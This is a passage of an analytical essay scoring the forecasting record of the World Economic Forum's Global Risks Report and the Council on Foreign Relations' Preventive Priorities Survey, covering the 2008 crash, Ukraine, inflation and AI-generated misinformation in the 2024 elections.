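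Whether a change is rational also depends on what caused it. Granados Franco (2020), in *15 years of risk*, gives four reasons why concern had moved from the economy to the climate:

- Young people had campaigned on climate change.
- Scientists had published better data, including a 2019 assessment of biodiversity and a revised record of sea temperatures.
- More people had experienced extreme weather.
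- Respondents had become used to a weak economy.

The new data are a good reason for respondents to change their ratings. Personal experience is a weaker one, because a Belgian who lives through a heatwave learns little about global risk that worldwide records don't already show. Protests can draw attention to neglected evidence, but they aren't themselves evidence of danger. Getting used to a weak economy doesn't make it safer. Granados Franco thought the speed of the shift was "potentially troubling", because respondents who focused on one kind of risk could develop blind spots about the other.

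### Experts and the availability heuristic

Even experts are susceptible to vivid recent examples. Dan Ly (2021) studied American emergency doctors who had just seen a patient with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Although one patient's diagnosis is almost no evidence that the next patient has a clot, the doctors tested other patients for the condition about 15% more often than usual over the next ten days, then went back to their normal rate.

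Experience doesn't necessarily stop recent cases from skewing people's judgment. In an experiment by Silvia Mamede and colleagues (2010), hospital residents evaluated some cases and then diagnosed others that looked similar but had different causes. The second-year residents did worse on the lookalikes than on other cases, while the first-year residents didn't. The second-years improved when they had to work through the evidence step by step.

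News coverage can have a similar effect on people who haven't experienced an event. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) compared coverage of causes of death in two American newspapers with official statistics. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers carried about three times as many articles on homicide. Members of the public tended to overestimate deaths from the causes that received more coverage. This correlation doesn't establish that coverage caused the errors, because newspapers may also cover what readers already fear.

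Justin Gallagher (2014) found stronger evidence in sales of flood insurance. Take-up rose by about 9% in American communities after a flood and returned to its old level within about nine years. In communities that hadn't flooded but were in the same television market, take-up rose about a third as much. Homeowners aren't risk experts, but respondents to a global survey also learn about most disasters from the news.

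The closest evidence on professionals comes from an annual survey of risk managers, many of them actuaries, by the Society of Actuaries and its partners. The Society of Actuaries (2013) wrote that the 2008 financial crisis still influenced respondents in the survey after the 2011 one, but that the 2011 Japanese tsunami and the Arab Spring had less influence. *Emerging Risk Survey Reveals Risk Managers' Top Concerns* (Metro Atlanta CEO, 2024) reports that climate change fell from first among emerging risks in November 2023 to fourth in May 2024, and gives recency bias and the autumn hurricane season as possible reasons. The long-term danger from the climate can't have changed much in six months. But the May poll was a smaller follow-up, and part of the drop may reflect disruptive technology's rise to first place.

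By January 2026, climate risk had left the top five. In The Actuary's *The Risks Reshaping 2026*, the survey's co-author R. Dale Hall notes that 2025 was the first year in ten in which no hurricane made landfall in the continental United States. He also suggests that insurers now model such losses better, and mentions the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can only worry so much, so a new threat displaces older ones. If that idea is right, severity scores don't fully solve the displacement problem, because a new crisis can lower respondents' concern about everything else.

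Familiarity with a subject may protect people against this kind of influence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an experiment in which 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University raised their estimates of existential risk from AI by an average of six percentage points. None of the ten experts among them raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. Ten people are too few to establish much, and those who changed their minds may have heard good arguments. But most respondents to a global survey are not experts on most of the risks they rate, so they may be open to the same influence.

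Since 2022, the actuaries have run a second, shorter survey in the middle of the year, partly to keep recent events from having too much influence (Schraub and Rudolph, 2025, *Spotting Potential Hazards on the Horizon*). A second survey can't remove the bias, since there are recent events in May as well, but it does show which concerns last longer than six months.

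## Financial crisis, war and misinformation

Defenders of the Global Risks Report usually cite the 2008 financial crisis. In January 2007 the World Economic Forum ranked a "blow up in asset prices" fifth by likelihood and first by impact. A year later it ranked the same risk first on both measures, according to a summary chart the Forum printed in 2020. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In January 2009 the Forum wrote that the risks it had identified in both editions had "materialized with huge consequences".

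That is a better record than many economists had, but it is less impressive as evidence for the survey, partly because the survey did not exist yet.

### The 2008 crash

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2007* (2007) covers 23 risks, and most of its likelihood ratings came from expert opinion, not a questionnaire. The crash can therefore count as evidence for the accuracy of the Forum's network of experts, but not of the Global Risks Perception Survey.

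The warning was clear, and all of it was correct. House prices had doubled in real terms in most mature markets over ten years, price-to-income ratios were at record highs, and many experts feared "a major correction" that would hurt consumption, growth and other assets.

The probability was less good. At the lower end of 10–20% within ten years, the Forum's estimate implied that a trillion-dollar collapse probably wouldn't happen. Any figure in that band gets a Brier score between 0.64 and 0.81, far worse than answering 50%. It also looks low against the base rate. Tokyo's crash from 1990 and the dot-com crash from 2000 each wiped out more than a trillion dollars, and two such events in twenty years imply a chance of about 56% over the next ten. (If the Forum meant lasting economic damage and not just paper losses, the base rate is lower and 10–20% is easier to defend.)

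The danger was also public knowledge. American house prices had peaked in mid-2006. The Jerusalem Post's *Global agenda identifying the risks*, a commentary on the 2007 edition, describes an open argument between people who thought new financial instruments had spread risk safely and people like Warren Buffett, who thought they would blow up. Both sides agreed that the risk existed. The World Economic Forum's *How have global risks evolved?* (2015), an article by a writer for Zurich, puts the warning half a year before subprime mortgage delinquencies "gained speed". That overstates the lead time, since HSBC announced heavy losses on American subprime loans in February 2007, a month after the edition came out.

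Someone who read the whole 2007 report might not have worried about banks. The World Economic Forum wrote that the short-term outlook for the global economy "remains good" and cited a Citigroup forecast of 3.8% growth for 2008. It built its three scenarios around a pandemic, climate change and an oil shock. A housing bubble does burst in the climate scenario, but only after high oil prices have driven investors out of American assets. In the pandemic scenario, a large hedge fund fails, liquidity dries up around the world and computer trading models can't adjust. This resembles what happened in 2008, except that a virus starts it. The Forum understood how a financial panic would spread, but none of its scenarios began in the financial system.

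The press coverage had a similar emphasis. *Risk To World Economy Rises From Climate And Disease* (Capella, 2007), a report for the news agency AFP, opened with climate change, terrorism, pandemics and oil prices.

The 2008 edition came too late to predict the start of the crisis. Its press release, which survives as Insurance-Canada.ca's *2008* (2008), refers to "the systemic financial crisis of 2007-2008" and to a liquidity crunch that might set off an American recession within twelve months. The official committee that dates American recessions later put the start of this one in December 2007, the month before publication. The Forum gathered input from more than 100 people throughout 2007, so some gave their views before credit markets seized up in August and some after, and the two groups can't be separated.

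The edition gave a useful warning of how bad things might get. A vice chairman at Marsh & McLennan, one of the report's partners, said in the release that the Federal Reserve was projecting US$150 billion of direct subprime losses and that other losses could be considerably greater, which they were. The Forum had also raised its estimate of the likelihood of an asset price collapse. *Global Risks 2008*, a blog post written while the crisis was spreading that autumn, reads the edition's chart as putting it above 20%, the top band. The increase was reasonable, although anyone following the news in late 2007 would have made it too.

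### The warnings that stood beside it

Eight of the 23 risks appeared on at least one of the 2007 edition's two top-five lists. The table shows what happened with each over the ten-year horizon.

| Risk in the 2007 edition | Likelihood | Impact | What happened by early 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakdown of critical information infrastructure | 1st | Outside top 5 | No global breakdown |
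| Chronic disease in developed countries | 2nd | Outside top 5 | Already under way in 2007 |
| Oil price shock | 3rd | 5th | Yes, in 2008 |
| Hard landing in China | 4th | Outside top 5 | No |
| Collapse in asset prices | 5th | 1st | Yes, from 2007 to 2009 |
| Retrenchment from globalization | Outside top 5 | 2nd | Depends on the measure |
| Interstate and civil wars | Outside top 5 | 3rd | Yes, as in Syria, though such wars were already under way |
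| Pandemics | Outside top 5 | 4th | Only the mild influenza of 2009 |

The World Economic Forum's warning about oil prices was as accurate as its warning about asset prices, though people mention it much less. In its 2007 oil scenario, terrorists attack tankers in the Malacca Straits in early 2008 and the price passes US$150 a barrel. According to the Forum, the actual price rose from US$60 in early 2007 to US$145 in July 2008, roughly on the scenario's schedule but without an attack.

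The following year's edition was wrong about oil prices. With oil at a record high, the Forum saw "limited scope" for energy prices to fall over the next decade, according to Insurance-Canada.ca. Oil fell below US$40 by the end of 2008, and was below US$30 for a while in early 2016.

The clearest false alarm was a hard landing in China. The World Economic Forum ranked it among the top risks from 2007 to 2010, with an estimated cost of US$1 trillion in lost global output. In 2009 the Forum described the risk as growth falling to 6% or below, which is specific enough to check. Official growth fell to 6.1% in the first quarter of that year, but annual growth stayed well above 6% for most of the decade and didn't fall clearly below it until the pandemic. The 2015 article acknowledges that a slowdown as large as feared hadn't happened.

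Erwann Michel-Kerjan, who served on the report's advisory board, scored the same risk as a success. He points out in *The Future of Global Risk* (Scientific American, 2017) that China's economy grew by 14% in 2007 and would grow by less than half that in 2017. But a gradual slowdown over ten years is close to the opposite of a hard landing. He also counts the breakdown of information infrastructure as a hit because large data breaches had become routine, although stolen data is a different problem from a network that stops working. He cites Brexit and the 2016 American election as evidence of retrenchment from globalization. That might be fair, but the warning had no threshold, so it's hard to say what would have shown it to be wrong.

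The Chinese government announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan in November 2008, which probably prevented a deeper slump. This is at best a partial excuse for the China warning, because Beijing was responding to a collapse in exports that was already happening, and because the warnings covered ten years each, not just the slump of 2008–09.

After the crash, the Forum kept a collapse in asset prices first by both likelihood and impact in the 2009 and 2010 editions. World share prices had already fallen by more than half. They fell further until March 2009 and then rose for most of the next ten years. If the threshold is a loss of a trillion dollars, the warning still came true, because Chinese shares lost about three times that within weeks in 2015. If the threshold is another crisis like 2008, it didn't. The crash that came with COVID-19 began in February 2020, just after the 2010 edition's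 horizon ended. (In later editions the risk slid down the rankings, as the previous section described.)

The 2009 edition contains one correct forecast that gets too little credit. The World Economic Forum judged that fiscal crises had become more likely and more severe, and within about a year Greece was in trouble. Greece, Ireland and Portugal needed €273 billion in bailouts over 2010 and 2011. The forecast was vaguer about where crises would happen. The edition named six countries with high deficits (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain and Australia), but not Greece, Ireland or Portugal. A chart by Zurich also showed European countries as fairly alike in their exposure to economic risks, but over the next few years they split into creditors and debtors.

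The early editions were decent at identifying serious economic problems, but poor at distinguishing those that would lead to disaster from those that wouldn't. A reader in 2007 could not have told from the rankings that asset prices would crash and China's economy would not.

### Ukraine and inflation

The 2022 edition came out on 11 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. Its respondents ranked climate action failure, extreme weather and biodiversity loss as the most severe risks of the next ten years. The World Economic Forum reports that they considered geoeconomic confrontation, a new entry that year, the most severe geopolitical risk. It ranked near the bottom of the top ten, which did not include war between states.

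The World Economic Forum collected the survey answers between 8 September and 12 October 2021. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine that spring and then partly withdrawn them, and newspapers started to report the new build-up only at the end of October. It would therefore be unfair to blame respondents for ignoring that winter's warnings, which came after the survey closed.

But the question covered ten years, and over that period the base rate is a better guide than the news. At least three wars between states since 1980 had each killed more than 20,000 soldiers: the Iran–Iraq war, the Gulf War, and the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Three in about forty years implies a roughly even chance of another in the next ten. Respondents were judging severity, and few of the 37 risks listed are more severe than a large war. The low ranking was a mistake for much the same reason as the low impact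 rating of pandemics before 2020.

The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report had done better than its survey respondents on the pandemic. Its failure to warn of war in Ukraine is harder to excuse than theirs, because the American government had been warning of an invasion for weeks by the time the report was published. The opening chapter mentions military exercises around "tense areas, such as the Russia-Ukraine border and the Taiwan Strait", and lists tension between Europe and Russia as one reason why commodity prices might stay volatile. Neither remark would have led a reader to expect that a war might be weeks away.

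The Global Risks Report 2022 did better on inflation, which survey respondents had also left out of the top ten. It noted that prices were accelerating in many countries, that commodity prices had risen nearly 30% since the start of 2021, and that poorer households would suffer most. The report used more recent figures than respondents had when they answered three months earlier, but inflation was already well above target then. Respondents did rank "livelihood crises" as the second most immediate threat. This counts as anticipating the rise in the cost of living only on a generous reading, because the Forum's definition was about work, such as unemployment and insecure contracts. Unemployment fell in most rich countries in 2022.

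Respondents to the previous edition's survey had identified both risks but expected them too late. *The Global Risks*, a summary of the 2021 edition by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, lists price instability, commodity shocks and interstate conflict among the threats that respondents expected in three to five years. Counting from the survey in autumn 2020, that means late 2023 to late 2025, but inflation arrived within a year and the war within a year and a half. However, "three to five years" was the middle of three options and a natural choice for anyone unsure.

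### War and trade since 2022

The table follows the two geopolitical risks over the two-year horizon, along with the leading risk for the year of publication.

| Edition | War between states (from 2025, all state-based conflict) | Geoeconomic confrontation | Leading risk for the current year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Outside top 10 | Outside top 10 | Not asked |
| 2023 | Outside top 10 | 3rd | Energy supply crisis |
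| 2024 | 5th | 14th | Extreme weather |
| 2025 | 3rd | 9th | State-based armed conflict (23%) |
| 2026 | 5th | 1st | Geoeconomic confrontation (18%) |

Respondents for the 2023 edition answered in September and October 2022, more than six months into the largest European war since 1945. They ranked the cost-of-living crisis first over two years, and put energy, prices and food at the top for 2023 itself. War didn't make the two-year top ten, even though these problems were partly consequences of it. In the 2025 edition, the Forum acknowledges that respondents had overlooked armed conflict as a leading short-term risk two years earlier. A persistence forecast, which assumes that current conditions will continue, would have included it. The number of armed conflicts had been high since 2014, according to the Forum's own chart, and 2022 turned out to be the deadliest year for organised violence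 since the Rwandan genocide.

The energy warning for 2023 was mostly a false alarm. European gas prices passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, shortly before the survey opened, but were below €60 by the following February. This was partly due to a mild winter and partly to prevention, as Europeans had cut their gas use and imported a lot of liquefied gas. Most of these efforts began before the survey opened. The cost-of-living warning was more accurate, since inflation fell more slowly than gas prices.

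War then rose to fifth in the 2024 edition. Hamas attacked Israel two days before that survey closed, so the war in Gaza can't explain much of the rise. A year later, with wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan, 23% of respondents chose armed conflict as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2025, moving it from eighth to first. Part of the jump came from a change in the questionnaire. The entry had covered only conflict between states, but now also included civil wars, coups and terrorism.

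The World Economic Forum acknowledges that armed conflict ranked high because, with those wars going on, it was "nearly impossible not to think about such events" when answering. This describes the availability heuristic, but it doesn't make the answer wrong. The wars in Ukraine and Sudan continued through 2025, India and Pakistan fought briefly in May, and Israel and Iran went to war in June. Armed conflict in 2025 was a hit by almost any threshold, but assuming that 2025 would repeat 2024 would have produced the same hit.

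Some of the forecasts in that edition were more informative than the ranking. One was that a full-scale war between Iran and Israel would draw in the United States and could make American bases in the Gulf targets. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day. By contrast, the forecast for Ukraine ranged from further escalation to an uneasy freeze, so very little could have proved it wrong.

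The surveys did less well on trade confrontation. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) describes it as a "slow-burn" concern that has become urgent, because respondents ranked it 9th over ten years in 2022 and 2023 and 1st over two years in 2026. That comparison mixes two horizons. Over two years alone, the risk ranked 3rd in 2023, fell to 14th in 2024, and rose to 1st only after the American tariffs of spring 2025. Those tariffs fell within the two-year horizon of the 2024 edition, so respondents had downgraded the risk at the wrong time. In autumn 2024, with Donald Trump campaigning on tariffs, they ranked it 9th over two years but 3rd for 2025, which was a reasonably good forecast.

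In the 2026 edition, the leading risks over two years are geoeconomic confrontation, misinformation, societal polarization and extreme weather. It's too early to score that ranking because the two years aren't over. Respondents also chose geoeconomic confrontation as the top risk for 2026 itself, and within days of publication, Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, then dropped the threat. But respondents answered in August and September 2025, after months of trade disputes. A year without some new tariff or sanction would be surprising, and the Forum hasn't specified how much confrontation counts as a global crisis. The economic rankings may turn out to be more informative, because respondents moved a downturn up eight places to 11th and an asset bubble up seven to 18th before either had happened.

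### Misinformation and the 2024 elections

Misinformation and disinformation ranked first among risks over the next two years in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, after falling outside the top ten in the 2023 edition. Between the surveys for the 2023 and 2024 editions, OpenAI released ChatGPT and convincing fake images became easy to make. More than half of the respondents in autumn 2023 picked AI-generated misinformation as a likely crisis for 2024, when over sixty countries were due to hold national elections. The same respondents ranked adverse outcomes of AI only 29th over two years, so they seem to have been worried about misinformation rather than AI in general.

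The 2024 edition's two-year horizon has ended, while the 2025 edition's runs to 2027. What can be checked most directly is whether false content made with AI was common in the 2024 elections, and several groups counted it:

- Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia and the European Union.
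- The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about the American election and found that about 6% involved generative AI.
- Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London looked for AI fakes that had gone viral, and confirmed 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined.
- Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard asked WhatsApp users in rural India to donate their messages in late 2023, before the general election. About 1% of the widely forwarded messages contained AI-generated content.

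These counts all have gaps. Meta was reporting on its own platforms, fact-checkers see only a fraction of what circulates, and none of the totals can include fakes that nobody detects. The Indian study best addresses the fact-checkers' limited view, because it looked at what people actually received. Still, four quite different methods gave low figures, and it would take a lot of undetected fakes to change that conclusion.

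Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive; some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that in the deceptive cases, someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

To find out whether content changes anyone's mind, researchers need to control who sees it, not just count fakes. Hause Lin and colleagues did this with chatbots in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025. About two months before the 2024 American election, they had over 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. On a 100-point scale of support, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris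 voters 1.5 points towards him. These are large effects for political persuasion. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with an AI, and most people don't encounter propaganda that way. A shift of a few points in support also may not change how someone votes. The experiment is better evidence about what persuasive AI could do in later elections than about what fake content did in 2024.

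Many researchers think the fear was overblown. In October 2023, the month the survey closed, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that false content was already plentiful and cheap to produce, so making more of it would have little effect unless people wanted more. In 2024, Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Nature* and concluded that most people see little false content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group who already hold strong views and seek it out. On this view, the Forum's respondents overreacted to a vivid new technology.

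Ullrich Ecker and colleagues replied in the same journal that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than such findings suggest. They argued that beliefs such as the one that Democrats stole the 2020 American election build up over years of repetition. No ethical experiment could reproduce that process, so the lack of experimental proof is only weak evidence against an effect. They have a point, because a study that finds no measurable effect from one false post doesn't show that ten thousand such posts would have none.

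A count of AI fakes would also miss some serious harms. After a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport in July 2024, people spread a false story that the killer was an asylum seeker, and riots broke out in towns across England and in Northern Ireland. In December, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate who had come first. Annulling an election in a European Union country is a large event whatever the cause, though nobody has shown how many votes the campaign moved, and much of the problem was hidden promotion rather than false claims.

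Does any of this justify first place? The argument that harm is slow fits awkwardly with a two-year ranking. If misinformation does its damage over decades, it should stand higher on the ten-year list than on the two-year one, and respondents placed it lower, at 5th. (They did expect it to get worse, but by less than several other risks.)

In autumn 2023, respondents ranked misinformation four places above war between states, which is harder to defend. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded nearly 160,000 deaths in organised violence in 2024 alone, and no plausible estimate of the direct harm from misinformation over the following two years comes close. The World Economic Forum argues that false information "amplifies the other leading risks", including war and extreme weather. That could well be true, but then the ranking counts some of the damage from wars twice, once under war and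 once under misinformation.

The worry that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections on a large scale looks like a false alarm. The broader worry about misinformation can't be judged, because respondents never had to specify what misinformation would do, to whom, or by when. The Forum's 2013 Global Risks report did at least describe how false information spreads online, in a chapter published years before most people were worried about it.

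### The verdicts

The last column shows how far the event was already visible when people gave their ratings.

| Edition and rating | What happened | Verdict | Already visible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007: asset price collapse, 5th by likelihood and 1st by impact | Global financial crisis | Hit, with too low a probability | Partly |
| 2007: oil price shock, 3rd by likelihood | Oil reached US$145 in 2008 | Hit | Partly |
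| 2007–2010: hard landing in China | Growth slowed gradually | False alarm | No |
| 2007: retrenchment from globalization, 2nd by impact | Brexit and a new American trade policy, nine years later | Cannot be judged | No |
| 2008: asset price collapse, 1st on both measures | The crisis got much worse | Hit on severity only | Yes |
| 2009: fiscal crises rated likelier and more severe | Bailouts of Greece, Ireland and Portugal | Hit | Partly |
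| 2009–2010: asset price collapse, 1st on both measures | No second global crisis within ten years | False alarm, unless US$1 trillion is enough | Yes |
| 2021: prices and interstate conflict, in three to five years | Both came within a year and a half | Right risks, wrong dates | No |
| 2022: interstate conflict, outside top 10 | Invasion of Ukraine | Miss | Partly |
| 2022: inflation, outside top 10 | Highest inflation in about forty years | Miss | Yes |
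| 2023: cost-of-living crisis, 1st over two years | Inflation fell but stayed above target | Hit | Yes |
| 2023: energy supply crisis, leading risk for the year | Gas prices collapsed | False alarm, partly through prevention | Yes |
| 2024: geoeconomic confrontation, 14th over two years | American tariffs of 2025 | Miss | No |
| 2025: armed conflict, 1st for the year | Wars continued and new ones began | Hit | Yes |
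| 2024: AI-generated misinformation, a leading risk for the year | Few AI fakes in the elections, no known effect on results | False alarm | Partly |
| 2024–2025: misinformation in general, 1st over two years | Riots in Britain, annulled vote in Romania | Cannot be judged | Partly |
| 2026: geoeconomic confrontation, 1st over two years | Horizon not yet over | Too early | Yes |

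## Whether other recurring expert surveys did better

The World Economic Forum asks a mixed group of professionals about broad categories of risk, mostly over two or ten years. Other organisations ask about narrower events or shorter periods, or survey different groups. Comparing their results with the Forum's gives only a rough idea of how each feature affects a survey's accuracy, because most of these surveys differ from the Forum's in more than one way.

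### Thirty conflicts, one year ahead

The Council on Foreign Relations has run its Preventive Priorities Survey every year since 2008. Each survey covers only the next calendar year and lists specific conflicts, such as renewed fighting between India and Pakistan, instead of a general category like "state-based armed conflict".

Paul Stares, the survey's director, describes three stages in *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (2025). In October, staff collect suggestions of possible conflicts through social media, and the Council's regional experts narrow them to thirty that seem plausible in the coming year and harmful to American interests. In November, staff send the list to officials, academics and other foreign-policy experts. About 15,000 people received the latest survey, and about 620 (4%) answered. Staff then sort the conflicts into three tiers of priority.

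Respondents rate each conflict's likelihood and its impact on American interests as high, moderate or low. High likelihood means "probable to highly likely", moderate means an even chance, and low means improbable. These are crude probabilities, but the Forum didn't attach any probabilities to its 1-to-5 and 1-to-7 likelihood ratings.

A conflict enters the top tier if respondents rate it high on one measure and at least moderate on the other, so the tiers don't rank conflicts by likelihood alone. In the 2026 survey, respondents rated an escalation of the war in Sudan the most likely of all thirty events, but it is in the second tier because they rated its impact on the United States low.

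### How it did in the years of big surprises

| Year | Event | Was it on the list? | Likelihood and impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Arab uprisings | Egypt and Yemen, but not Tunisia, Libya, Syria or Bahrain | Likelihood not rated |
| 2014 | Russia seizes Crimea | No, only among respondents' own suggestions | Not rated |
| 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine | A smaller clash was | Moderate, high |
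| 2023 | Hamas attacks Israel | Not in the top tier | Below the top tier, if rated at all |
| 2026 | The United States attacks Venezuela | Yes | High, high |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *United States Preventive Priorities for 2011* came from an earlier version of the method, in which experts commented on a draft but didn't rate anything. It lists 27 possible crises and states that their order implies nothing about likelihood. It included instability in Egypt, Yemen, Iraq and Saudi Arabia but didn't call these scenarios probable. In a newsletter that March, Stares (2011) wrote that much of the turmoil in the Arab world "was anticipated", because the list had included them as "probable scenarios".

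It also missed four of the six countries with major uprisings. The list included seven of the 22 Arab League members, for various reasons, so a random pick of seven members would also have included about two of the six. The suggested causes of trouble in Egypt were a succession struggle or a terrorist attack, not mass protest.

Micah Zenko, who worked on the survey, acknowledged in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gauging Top Global Threats in 2012* that it had omitted Libya and Syria. In *Forecasting U.S. Preventive Priorities for 2012*, he argued that "nobody could have foreseen" that slapping a Tunisian fruit vendor would set off uprisings across the region. He was right about the trigger, but a list of unstable countries doesn't need to predict it. The 2012 list included Libya, Syria and Bahrain, after uprisings had begun in all three.

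The 2014 failure was also an omission. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2014* (Stares, 2013) reports a survey from November 2013, three months before Russia seized Crimea. Ukraine wasn't among the thirty conflicts respondents were asked to rate. They could add their own suggestions, and one of the most common was possible Russian intervention in "Georgia, Ukraine, and other former Soviet states". So some experts were worried, but the survey's format didn't show how many there were or how worried they were.

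A year later, Stares (2014), in *Preventive Priorities Survey 2015*, wrote that the conflicts of 2014 had "caught many people by surprise", and named Ukraine, Nigeria, Israel and the Palestinian territories, Iraq, and Yemen. The previous survey did better than this suggests. Its respondents had given a high likelihood to civil war in Iraq, sectarian violence in Nigeria and a stronger al-Qaeda in Yemen. They were clearly right about Iraq and Nigeria, but only partly right about Yemen, where the Houthi movement, not al-Qaeda, captured the capital.

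The same edition put the fighting in eastern Ukraine, which had already started, in the top tier and dropped attacks by the Somali group al-Shabab on neighbouring countries. In April 2015 al-Shabab killed 148 people at a university in Kenya. Again, respondents had suggested the danger themselves. The survey deserves little credit for this, because respondents make many suggestions and most don't come true (the 2014 ones included a Chinese attack on Taiwan and unrest after Fidel Castro's death). But the Council could easily ask a second group of respondents to rate the suggestions.

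### Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

The survey did better on Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. Stares's *Conflicts to Watch in 2022* reports that in November 2021 respondents rated "increased fighting in eastern Ukraine or a major military clash in contested areas" as having an even chance of happening and a high impact. A month or two earlier, the Forum's respondents had left war between states out of their top ten.

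Timing explains some of the difference, because the Russian build-up became news between the two surveys. Naming the conflict also mattered, because a respondent who reads "eastern Ukraine" will think about the troops on its border.

At a panel discussion in January 2023, a journalist asked Stares how accurate the surveys had been. In the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Worry About in 2023* (2023), the answer was that respondents had given "an even chance of Russia invading Ukraine". But the scenario they had rated was broad enough to include minor fighting, so their estimate for a full invasion could have been anything up to 50%. Still, the survey put Ukraine among the ten top priorities, which was useful to readers.

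Stares also said the survey's "batting average" over fifteen years was good enough for baseball's Hall of Fame, whose batters typically got a hit about 30% of the time, but didn't give a figure for the survey. Stares added that the survey is "not so much a forecasting tool" as a way of being sensitive to risk, which is close to the Forum's defence. Nobody outside the Council seems to have published an evaluation of the survey's record.

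*Conflicts to Watch in 2023* (Stares, 2023) lists seven top-tier risks from that year's survey. One is a military confrontation between Israel and Iran, but none concerns Hamas, Gaza or the Palestinians. In October 2023, Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. A month later, respondents put a wider Israel–Hamas war among their leading concerns for 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Survey Identifies the Top Global Concerns for 2024*.

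The clearest success came in the 2026 survey. In November 2025, respondents gave a high likelihood to direct American strikes in Venezuela, a new item. On 3 January, American forces struck Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. There had been plenty of warning, as the United States had been attacking boats in the Caribbean since September and had sent an aircraft carrier. But it hadn't yet struck Venezuelan territory on that scale, so anyone who expected 2026 to resemble 2025 would have missed it. Respondents also gave an even chance to renewed conflict between Iran and Israel, which began at the end of February. The rest of the 2026 list can't be scored until the year is over.

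### Scoring everything in the top tier

The table covers all twelve top-tier items in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventive Priorities Survey 2025* (2025), because looking only at famous events would leave out the false alarms. Respondents answered the survey in November 2024. The verdicts involve some judgement, since the survey has no thresholds.

| Possible event in 2025 | Likelihood | Under way in 2024? | Happened in 2025? |
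| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War in Gaza continues and deepens the humanitarian crisis | High | Yes | Yes |
| More conflict in the West Bank | High | Yes | Yes |
| Iran and Israel escalate, drawing in the United States | High | Partly | Yes |
| Criminal violence in Haiti defeats stabilization efforts | High | Yes | Yes |
| Russian pressure causes unrest in eastern Europe | High | Partly | Partly |
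| Russian gains lead to a ceasefire that favours Moscow | High | Partly | No |
| American forces at the Mexican border trigger a humanitarian crisis | High | No | No |
| Lebanon's state collapses faster amid continued fighting | High | Yes | No |
| Political violence in the United States | Moderate | Partly | Yes |
| Severe crisis over Taiwan | Moderate | No | No |
| Highly disruptive cyberattack on American infrastructure | Moderate | No | No |
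| Armed confrontation in the South China Sea | Moderate | No | No |

About half the events that respondents considered probable happened, as did one of the four they gave an even chance. The events rated more likely did happen more often, but both groups happened less often than their ratings implied. So did the seven top-tier items for 2023, all rated at even chances. A surge in migration to the United States clearly happened, and the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in Russia partly matches a predicted "power struggle in Moscow". The other five didn't happen, at least not on the scale described.

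At most three of the eleven events given an even chance occurred across the two years. If each event had a 50% chance and the events were independent, three or fewer would occur about 11% of the time, so this result only weakly suggests that the chances were overestimated.

The forecasts of a cyberattack cover more years. Respondents gave it an even chance in 2014, 2015, 2022, 2023 and 2025, and no attack in those years clearly qualifies. If the odds had been even each year, the probability of no attack in all five would be 1 in 32. The attacks that come closest to qualifying are those on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and the payment processor Change Healthcare in 2024. If both count, the base rate would be two in the twelve years from 2014 to 2025, or about 17% a year.

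One cause may be that the Council words some items as detailed stories, which can seem more likely because they are easier to imagine. The 2026 list includes a resumption of North Korean nuclear tests that raises tensions and triggers an armed confrontation involving the United States. If each of those three steps had a 50% chance given the one before, the whole sequence would have a 12.5% chance. Respondents gave it an even chance. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break diplomatic relations for any reason, and another how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although a break with an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

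Respondents may also have overcorrected after Russia invaded Ukraine. At the 2023 panel, David Miliband, a former British foreign secretary, said that an even chance of a crisis over Taiwan was much too high. He suggested polling 500 experts who weren't American, to check for groupthink. Stares replied that many people had dismissed the chance of a Russian invasion and were now "questioning their own judgement about the likelihood of anything". Such doubt is reasonable after one surprise, but it can make a survey less informative if it leads respondents to rate nearly everything as likely. In both the 2025 and 2026 surveys, respondents gave 28 of the 30 items at least an even chance.

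A persistence forecast, which assumes that current conditions will continue, would also match much of the record in the table. All five events that happened were at least partly under way in 2024, and none of the four that would have been new occurred. Outside the top tier, respondents deserve some credit for giving an even chance to a breakdown of the ceasefire between India and Pakistan, who fought in May 2025. But the border war between Thailand and Cambodia that July wasn't on the list or among the published suggestions, though it appeared among the suggestions a year later.

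### Asking scholars a yes-or-no question

The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project polls international relations scholars at American universities. Some of its questions have a clear answer soon after the poll, which makes them much easier to check.

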